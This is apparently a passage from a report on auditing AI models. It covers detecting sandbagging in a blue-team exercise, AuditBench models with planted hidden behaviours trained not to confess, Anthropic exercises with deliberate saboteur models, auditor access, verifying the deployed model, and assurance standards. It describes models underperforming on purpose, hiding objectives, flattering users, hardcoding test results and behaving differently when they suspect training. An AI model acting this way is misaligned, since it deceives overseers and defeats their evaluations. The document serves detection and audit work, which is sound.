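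### Looking for sandbagging in the answers

In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It found nothing wrong with Cedar by either method, because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The AI agents that helped read the transcripts flagged honest models far too readily. One flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 per cent as a possible attempt to look average.

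Yew is the most worrying false alarm, because the blue team's honest comparison model was the same model without the padding. The team found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. They had expected Yew to be more capable than the comparison model, so ordinary incompetence looked deliberate. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a large commercial model that happens to be bad at something.

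The prompting tests were based on the assumption that changing a prompt's wording would improve a sandbagging model's performance more than an honest model's. But Cedar improved less than Yew. Some honest models improved with prompts that should have made no difference, and the prompts that helped differed from model to model, so the comparison model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

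Psychologists have a more direct test for people who may be faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as someone guessing. Anyone who scores well below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 15 or fewer right only about 1 per cent of the time. A score that low from a model would be good evidence of sandbagging, and the auditor wouldn't need to see inside the model.

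When told to underperform, the small models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks the same position scores about the same as one that guesses, so it passes the test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) suggests looking for the favoured positions. Llama-3-8B gave option E or F 58 per cent of the time when told to underperform. Such a preference might work as a warning sign, but an honest model that is guessing may also favour one letter.

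Auditors can also ask a model the same questions with and without giving it a reason to answer incorrectly. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model reads a notice that it will lose its capability for sabotage if it answers too many questions correctly. A lower score with the notice would be evidence of a propensity to sandbag, but it would not establish what the model can do, since the model might also be holding back without the notice.

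### Looking for sandbagging in the activations

The blue team also trained linear probes to tell whether a model had instructions to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to the test answers. The probes were the only method in the first phase that gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests. The team would have done somewhat better by relying on the probes more.

The team had good reasons not to rely on the probes. Baobab's and Oak's double negatives set them off, which the team could see but couldn't correct for. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. The probes on Oak didn't work at all. The team found this out by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that the probe scores didn't rise, an easy check that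 any auditor could copy.

Later work gives more reason for caution about probes. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes flagged 99 per cent of the examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. Probes trained with better controls mostly failed on models from new training runs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

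Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. This should make an honest model perform worse, but it might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance and raise its score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) called this improvement a reliable signal of sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the game, the best score with noise averaged 9 per cent above the normal score on tests where the model was sandbagging and 4 per cent above on tests where it was performing well. Both figures varied a lot. The difference is probably real but too small to show that a particular model is sandbagging.

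They also examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders after the game, and found active features for hedging and programming errors. But one of the most active features in the original, honest Llama model was for explaining refusals of unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor might well have taken this as evidence of sandbagging too.

### Further training

In the second phase, the blue team took one worked solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. One example may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but it should be too little to teach a new one.

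Cedar improved greatly on test after test, and the team correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. Maple didn't show the same pattern, so the team became less suspicious of it. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge or to train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues did some of this work afterwards and think it would probably have led the team to the correct verdict on both models, which would have brought its total to four out of five.

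Baobab would probably still have been a false alarm, because it gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training. The comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning questions, so honest models also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The procedure exaggerated the gains a little, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score. The size of the gain also doesn't show how much a model was holding back. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges but had been hiding only 13 points' worth of ability.

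These false alarms matter less if the auditor only wants to know what the model can do. Training on one example brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models, and when it raised an honest model's score, the new score was a better measurement of that model's ability. A regulator may want to know whether a developer cheated, but an auditor assessing whether a capability is absent can report the score after training without deciding whether the earlier low score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

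The training has to be on the right task. Training Cedar on a science question also improved its hacking, but training Oak on reasoning or programming didn't improve Oak's. The team took this as a sign that Oak was honest. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped neither of them.

The need for a worked solution is a serious limitation for the hardest tests. When AISI built Zero Energy, for example, it had no solution it could use to train a model that failed the test. Taylor and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts, when nobody can write a solution but a program can check the result. This requires the model to succeed at least occasionally.

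The red team trained its models to underperform, so the exercise most closely resembles a developer trying to fool a regulator. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it might have to reason about sandbagging in writing. It might also be harder to catch, because it could perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and underperform again later.

### AuditBench

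With five models and one blue team, AISI could not estimate rates reliably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gets a larger sample by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat the same investigation many times. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

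They also trained the models not to confess. Before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models that had learned it from example conversations confessed on about 9 per cent. The stricter of two versions of the training not to confess reduced these figures to 2 and 1 per cent, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work.

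The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups. It could always talk to the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a language model judged any of them right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
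| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools are black-box. The helper writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns all the results. Without the helper, the agent didn't use the tools well, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stricter training against confession, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

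Sparse autoencoders helped with one version of a model that is quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in eight of 16 runs with them and one of 16 without them, but text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected results. The features found in that model were related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

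A success rate of 58 per cent doesn't mean that an audit would be right 58 per cent of the time. Allowing ten guesses is generous, and the results include no false-alarm rate because every model in the main experiment had a hidden behaviour. The 896 runs of each set-up covered only 14 behaviours, so the rates are less precise than 896 independent runs would give.

### Two exercises at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. A team can take this test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic later gave the same test to an AI agent, which solved it 13 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 42 per cent when researchers ran many copies of the agent and pooled their findings.

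The researchers found that access to interpretability tools and a search tool for the model's training data was key to winning in these runs. They had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so its success rate on a new puzzle might be lower.

For a second exercise, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without hiding it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor used these and the agent's reports to sort all five models correctly within two hours, a result that guessing would produce about one time in 32.

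The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the averages and overall summary did not show this. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

AuditBench and both Anthropic exercises concern behaviour, not capability, so we can't infer from their success rates how often auditors would catch a sandbagging model. An auditor who asks the right question can see sabotage or flattery, but a sandbagging model may produce only wrong answers, as a weak model would. The more practical lessons should still apply to capability audits, where auditors also have to find a few important transcripts among thousands and should test a tool with the people or agents who will use it.

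### Whether the planted property is realistic

A blind experiment can mislead if the model doesn't have the intended property. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. It required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The comparison with Qwen3-14B suggests that the 13 were AuditBench's smaller Qwen models, not the Llama models behind its main results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama model did, but this is a weaker requirement.

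Planting a property in a model can leave clues that a natural property would not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that had learned false facts from artificial documents. Auditors could often discover the false fact just by asking about "surprising beliefs", because the documents had described the facts as surprising. A method that relied on this clue would do very well in the experiment but would probably fail to find a property that had not been planted.

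*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends measuring how often the planted behaviour appears, whether the altered model has kept its knowledge and general ability, and whether its reasoning and activations still look natural. According to the paper, the original study of Anthropic's hidden-objective model reported only how often the behaviour appeared.

### Evidence in a written report

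An audit normally ends in a report, so it also matters whether the report uses its evidence properly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. A language model wrote a report on each passage under each of ten conditions, for a total of 600 reports. The instructions stayed the same across conditions, and only the supporting evidence changed.

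"Surface" evidence consisted of selected quotations and notes on the passage. Internal evidence came from sparse autoencoders and similar tools, applied to a second model as it read the passage. Five reviewers took part in checking the reports for the four main conditions, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for three of them:

| | Surface evidence | Internal evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
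| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Grounding in the passage | 4.52 | 3.25 | 4.50 |
| Usefulness | 4.68 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were almost as correct as those based on surface evidence alone, but they were much worse at tying their claims to the text. The comparison somewhat favours surface evidence, because it supplied suitable quotations. Part of the misuse score also covers irrelevant internal evidence, and the surface reports had no internal evidence to misuse. Reports with both kinds were the most useful, but they had seven times as many pieces of evidence as those with surface evidence alone, so the extra material may have helped regardless of its source.

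In the fourth condition, Yoo gave the model internal evidence from the wrong passage. Thirty-nine of the 60 reports were still largely correct but seriously misused the evidence. The model could read the right passage, so it reached sensible conclusions, but it supported them with irrelevant citations. It warned that its evidence was weak in only three of the 39 reports. A reader who judged the reports by their conclusions would have missed the problem.

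Yoo used small models. The one that wrote the reports had about seven billion parameters, and the one that supplied the internal evidence had two billion. A stronger model might have noticed the mismatch. Yoo also says the study was not a capability audit. The passage contained the right answer, whereas in a capability audit the model's internals may be a main source of evidence. A bad citation could do more harm than it did here if an auditor has no independent way to check the conclusion.

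### Why the results on internal access differ

AuditBench's agent did best with black-box tools, while internal access was key to finding the hidden objective in Anthropic's exercise. In the UK exercise, black-box methods failed on Cedar, but probes gave a correct warning. The results differ partly because the hidden properties did. Flattery shows up in conversation, so an auditor may need only a wide range of prompts to find it. But no prompt the blue team tried made Cedar's wrong answers look deliberate.

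In both studies of hidden behaviour, the most useful clues came from the training that had planted the behaviour. AuditBench's best black-box tools worked partly by getting models to reproduce the kind of text they had learned from. For example, when asked to write a user's message, the model that favours Anthropic's staff invented users who worked at Anthropic. In the hidden-objective puzzle, the agent could search the training data directly. An auditor may find no such clues if a property emerged gradually from ordinary training.

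The studies agree more closely on how hard it is to know when to trust internal evidence. AISI's blue team got a correct warning about Cedar from its probes but didn't rely on it, while Yoo's model cited irrelevant evidence without qualification. Auditors could guard against both mistakes by first testing each tool on several honest models and several with planted hidden properties. The blue team's mistakes with Yew and Maple showed that one honest model isn't enough.

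## Access to the model and proof that the right model was tested

AISI's blue team had the suspect models' weights, so it could read their activations and train them further. Auditors of commercial models usually get much less access. They may also have to rely on the developer's assurance that the model they test is the one customers will use.

### What each type of access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for giving auditors more than *black-box access*, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Nobody can try every input, so an auditor who finds nothing may have tried the wrong ones. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token. *White-box access* covers the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how small changes to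 an input would change the output. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from the developer's staff.

| Access | Error it helps an auditor avoid | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, with safeguards on | Missing something the product does readily | A refusal or filter may hide an ability |
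| Black-box, with safeguards off and the model's written reasoning visible | Mistaking a refusal for an inability | Poor prompts or sandbagging may hide an ability |
| Token probabilities | Missing a rare answer because of too few samples | They reveal little about long tasks |
| Further training | Missing an ability that prompts don't bring out | The model may have learned something new |
| Activations and gradients | Missing failures that no ordinary prompt would trigger | The auditor may misread the internal evidence |
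| Documents and staff | Counting memorised answers as ability, or testing the wrong set-up | The documents may be incomplete or wrong |

Access to token probabilities can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer 1 per cent of the time. An auditor who sees only text needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the developer's interface reports the word's probability, the auditor can read the 1 per cent from a single query. This doesn't work for an attack on a company network, where success depends on thousands of steps.

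The case for white-box access is strongest for finding problems. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. They also think white-box access can help show that a problem is absent. If a classifier couldn't tell from a model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be evidence that the model doesn't flatter users according to their politics. But the classifier can miss information that is there, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Deeper access also doesn't guarantee a better audit, since AuditBench's agent did best with black-box tools.

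The EU's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
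|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version that doesn't refuse | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, training on the evaluator's own data | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, training with custom objectives | Full internal reports, details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release depends on the results |

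They match these levels to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is their own reading. By their account, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026, and evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They count training on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors could do, because labels such as "grey-box" and "white-box" are ambiguous on their own.

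### The developers' case for limits

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends providing "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also says that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which are often difficult to supply.

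Giving evaluators access to a model creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version that does not refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may pass know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

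The developer usually decides what counts as "minimum necessary", and an auditor who doesn't know that an unfavourable test result exists can't ask for it. Casper and colleagues add that developers have an incentive to limit access because an audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management. They also argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

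Several arrangements would give auditors deeper access without handing them the weights:

- **Remote access.** Auditors send their code to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. They could first develop the code on a mock model. The results can still leak secrets, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parameters.
- **On-site work.** Auditors use the model in a secure room at the developer's offices. This gives them more freedom, but they have to travel there.
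- **Secure enclaves.** Special hardware runs the tests while hiding the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to become more efficient for large models.
- **Legal duties.** Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already bind financial auditors, who also see valuable secrets.

An enclave probably suits a fixed set of tests better than open-ended exploration, because the parties have to agree on the code beforehand. On-site work or a flexible remote connection would be more practical for red-teaming.

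### A valid result about the wrong model

Even an auditor with full access may be testing a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation. A longer evaluation therefore allows better tests, but the released model can differ more from the version tested. The auditor can reduce this problem by repeating the most important tests on the final version.

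The tested system and the released product may also have different safeguards and tools. A test with the safeguards off shows what the model's parameters make possible, which matters if someone steals the model or gets around its filters. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get from the product. A finding that the model cannot do a task may no longer hold if it is given a tool such as a web browser.

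Other differences appear after release, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts. A company that hosts other developers' models may also quietly substitute a cheaper model to save money.

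### Hashes and hardware attestation

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of parameters changes the hash. With a sound hash function, it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash, so matching hashes show that the tested and deployed files are identical.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file, or show which prompts, filters and tools surround it. A mismatch can be harmless, since saving the same parameters in another format changes the hash but not the model's behaviour.

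*Hardware attestation* lets an auditor check that a running computer has loaded the file. It uses a secure enclave, or *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which isolates a program even from the computer's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a procedure in which the hardware computes a hash of the code and data it has loaded, then signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and keep the list of expected hashes up to date.

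*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the whole audit in such an enclave. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the questions, and the hardware signs the results. Users can then check in a public registry that they are using the audited model. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1.

The slowdown from using a TEE looks manageable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed of an eight-billion-parameter model with and without a TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 per cent. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15 per cent. The tests used a single graphics processor, so the slowdown may differ for large models that need many.

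Availability is a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two major services for running AI models, don't offer attested responses through the APIs that customers' software uses. Both companies already sell some of the underlying technology.

Hashes and attestation don't have error rates as statistical tests do, but an auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a TEE runs whatever code it receives. If that code sends every tenth request to a cheaper model elsewhere, the attestation will still be accurate, and the auditor would have to read the code to discover the rerouting.

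### Statistical signatures in the outputs

Without the provider's cooperation, an auditor can only look in the responses for signs that they came from a different model. The obvious methods work badly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from *quantised* versions, which store each parameter less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores can also be too close to tell the versions apart. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU and its quantised version scored 77.8. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much either, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

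More sensitive methods compare the model with an earlier sample of its own behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" many times and record the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They compare averages because the probabilities vary slightly from run to run. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method detected the changes with an AUC of 0.915. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the necessary probabilities.

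A 2026 method needs only text. It searches for *border inputs*, short prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the unchanged model still alternates between the two, but after even a small change it usually gives the same one every time. The test takes three samples from each of five such prompts. If every tie is even, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five in only about one test in a thousand. The method had an AUC of 0.9 and would cost $2.20 a year. The researchers found border inputs for 78 per cent of the 131 services they tried.

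Both methods can detect a change without revealing what changed. They also need sample outputs from the audited model, preferably collected through the same service, because different hardware can alter the outputs.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a different problem, in which a provider sends only some requests to a substitute. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each response would be if that model had written it:

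$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's probabilities at that point. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The method therefore adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the responses with $z$ above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain.

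With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 ordinary honest services. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of requests, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the claimed model's own previous release. In one setting, the method essentially never detected the older model when it answered 10 per cent of requests, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it answered a quarter. This is a serious gap because an auditor may well need to distinguish two successive versions.

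Repeating a check also makes a false alarm more likely. With a false alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, twelve independent monthly checks would produce at least one false alarm 58 per cent of the time, although most of the honest services had rates below 1 per cent. One service that added its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79 to 99 per cent of tests. Those may be false alarms if the audit covered only the model's parameters, but they are useful warnings if it covered the whole product.

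A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. The prompt "x" would be easy to recognise, while the natural conversations used by API-TAIL would be harder. But API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. "No change detected" is itself an absence claim, and the auditor should report it with the size of change the method could have detected.

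### When a modified model counts as new

Under the AI Act, a developer may have new duties if a modified model counts as a distinct model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to measure how much a modified model differs from the original. It is another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, by the same four researchers who proposed using ADeLe to define general-purpose models.

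Their preferred method compares the two versions' ability scores in the same four domains and adds up the differences:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{\text{old},i} - C_{\text{new},i}|$$

The distance is 0.8 whether all four scores rise by 0.2 or one rises by 0.8 and the rest stay the same. The study prefers this sum to the largest single difference, which would separate these cases, because successive changes in the same direction add up. This advantage depends on comparing each version with the original. If a regulator set the threshold at 0.5 and compared each version only with the one before, ten updates of 0.1 would never reach it, though together they come to 1.0.

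The profile shows broad changes but can miss narrow ones, and none of the four domains is computer intrusion. The alternative is to compare answers item by item. Suppose two versions each score 80 out of 100:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 0 |

Two versions of a model that each answer 80 of 100 test items correctly can differ on as many as 40 items. In that case, the 20 items that only the new version gets right could all be about exploiting software flaws, and the 20 it now gets wrong could all be about history. A safety auditor who compared only the total scores would miss this very important change.

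If the two sets of errors were independent, the versions would both be right or both be wrong on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ per cent of items. The actual figure is 60 per cent, so correcting for chance as in Cohen's kappa gives $(0.60 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = -0.25$. CAPA, the measure suggested in the study, also uses the probabilities the model gives each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

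Before drawing conclusions, the auditor should run the old version twice to see how much its results vary by chance. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each item right, it would get about 32 per cent of the items right in one run and wrong in the other.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indirect measures, such as the cost of the modification, the computation used for fine-tuning, and the amount and variety of data. These take much less work to check, but Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that researchers must first test how well they predict changes in behaviour. Removing an ability is much easier than adding one, and some training methods achieve more with less computation. In the UK sandbagging exercise, training on a single worked solution brought out the hidden abilities, so a threshold based on computation alone could miss an important change.

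The study sets no threshold for any measure because it treats thresholds as a policy choice. It also classifies better prompts and new tools as changes to the surrounding system, which don't create a new model. An auditor still has to account for these changes, because new tools can invalidate a finding even when the model is legally the same.

### How long to rely on a finding

A finding that a model has a capability stays true of the exact version and set-up tested, but a finding that it lacks one can fail even if the parameters never change, because people find better prompts, build better tools and use larger budgets. A date on the report is therefore useful, but the auditor should also name the events that would invalidate the finding sooner.

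The monitoring studies give a rough idea of how often services change. The 2025 study recorded 37 suspected changes among 189 services, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes come at random times, a service has about a 65 per cent chance of going six months without one and a 42 per cent chance of going a year. The 2026 study found a much higher rate, with changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days, but it covered mostly cheap services and used a different method. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

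Providers vary widely around these averages. The 2025 study found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Most of the suspected changes remain unconfirmed, and many may have had no effect on capabilities. An auditor should therefore use the averages to decide how often to check a model's identity, and base the expiry date mainly on how quickly tools and methods of elicitation improve. At the current pace, six months seems a reasonable maximum for a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

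| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Further training, including fine-tuning | The abilities the training could affect, plus a sample of the others |
| Quantisation or removal of parameters | Claims that the model works reliably, and its safeguards |
| New tools, a better harness or a larger budget | Tasks the model previously failed |
| New system prompt or filters | Claims about the deployed product and its safeguards |
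| New hardware or serving software | The model's identity, then a few tasks if the outputs differ |
| A much better method of elicitation | All absence claims that depended on the old method |
| An unexplained alarm from monitoring | The model's identity, then the most important findings |

Most of these events don't require a complete new audit. If an alarm goes off and the developer can prove that it changed only the serving software, a short rerun may be enough. If the developer can't explain the alarm, the auditor should suspend the finding for the deployed model until new tests are complete.

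## Standards and assurance levels for certifying claims

Even with full access and proof that the tested model is the deployed one, an auditor has to decide what conclusion to sign. Insurers, buyers and regulators will rely on that conclusion without seeing the logs, so its wording has to match the work the auditor did. Accountants faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, and some of their rules apply outside finance.

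### From evidence to a signed conclusion

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules for accountants around the world. Its general standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). People who aren't accountants can also use this standard if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control.

Suppose a developer reports that its model made 40 attempts to take over a simulated company network and completed none. Under ISAE 3000, the developer is the *responsible party*, and whoever ran the attempts is the *measurer or evaluator*. The *engaging party* commissions the audit, the *practitioner* carries it out, and the *intended users* rely on it. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post from a firm that audits AI, applies these roles to AI and notes that one organisation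 can hold several of them. The developer here could own the model, test it and hire the auditor.

The auditor needs *criteria* for judging the subject. Here they would define an attempt and a success, and specify the permitted tools and the budget. The auditor then looks for *misstatements*, differences between what the developer reported and what it should have reported under the criteria. Omissions count as misstatements, so the developer couldn't leave out a second network on which the model did better.

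The evidence has to be *sufficient* in quantity and *appropriate* in quality. Another 40 attempts with a budget too small to finish the attack would add quantity but hardly any quality. The auditor must consider evidence both for and against the developer's report. The auditor also asks the developer to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, and checks this statement against the other evidence.

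If the auditor can't get enough good evidence, perhaps because the developer won't release its logs, ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to sign a *qualified* conclusion, which accepts the report "except for" the part in doubt, to *disclaim* any conclusion, or to withdraw. If the evidence shows that the report is materially wrong, the conclusion must be qualified or *adverse*. Under these rules, an auditor can't just test what the developer made available and leave readers to work out what was missing.

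Few accountants can judge whether a harness brought out a model's full ability, so most would have to hire experts who can. An auditor who hires an expert must assess that expert's competence and objectivity, and remains fully responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

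ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. They differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts, and therefore in how much work the auditor does.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher | Acceptably low |
| Work | Fewer checks, with more if something looks wrong | A fuller assessment of where errors could arise, and checks designed to find them |
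| Form of the conclusion | Negative | Positive |
| Invented example | "Nothing we found causes us to believe that the developer's report of 40 failed attempts is materially misstated." | "In our opinion, the developer's report of 40 failed attempts follows the published test protocol in all material respects." |

The standard attaches no percentages to these levels. Limited assurance still has to increase users' confidence by a clearly worthwhile amount, and the auditor must state in the report that it provides substantially less assurance than the higher level would. An auditor who notices that a tool crashed during several attempts can't sign the negative wording until they have investigated enough to know whether the crashes make the report misleading.

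Readers could easily take "nothing we found" to mean "there is nothing to find". They could also misread the positive example, which is about the developer's report and not the model's ability. Even if it were certain that all 40 attempts took place and failed, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

An auditor could instead try to give reasonable assurance that the model cannot take over such networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has planned a general standard for testing AI. Its *Outline* (2025) acknowledges that evaluators can't assess some characteristics as rigorously as a high-assurance engagement would require, and that some characteristics of large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty. Auditors may therefore be able to give reasonable assurance about a test but not about the broader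 claim readers care about.

### What ISO/IEC certificates cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish several standards that developers and auditors may cite. Three of them are easy to mistake for evidence about a model.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | The organisation has a working system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits |
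| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier is competent and impartial enough to do this |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory can carry out particular kinds of test competently and produce valid results |

A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could require every new model to be tested for hacking ability with a limit of 10 million tokens. It could follow this rule perfectly and still miss an ability like GPT-6.2 Astra's, which needed far more tokens on AISI's simulated network. A management system certificate also typically lasts three years, with smaller checks in between, and a developer may release many models in that time without any change to the certificate.

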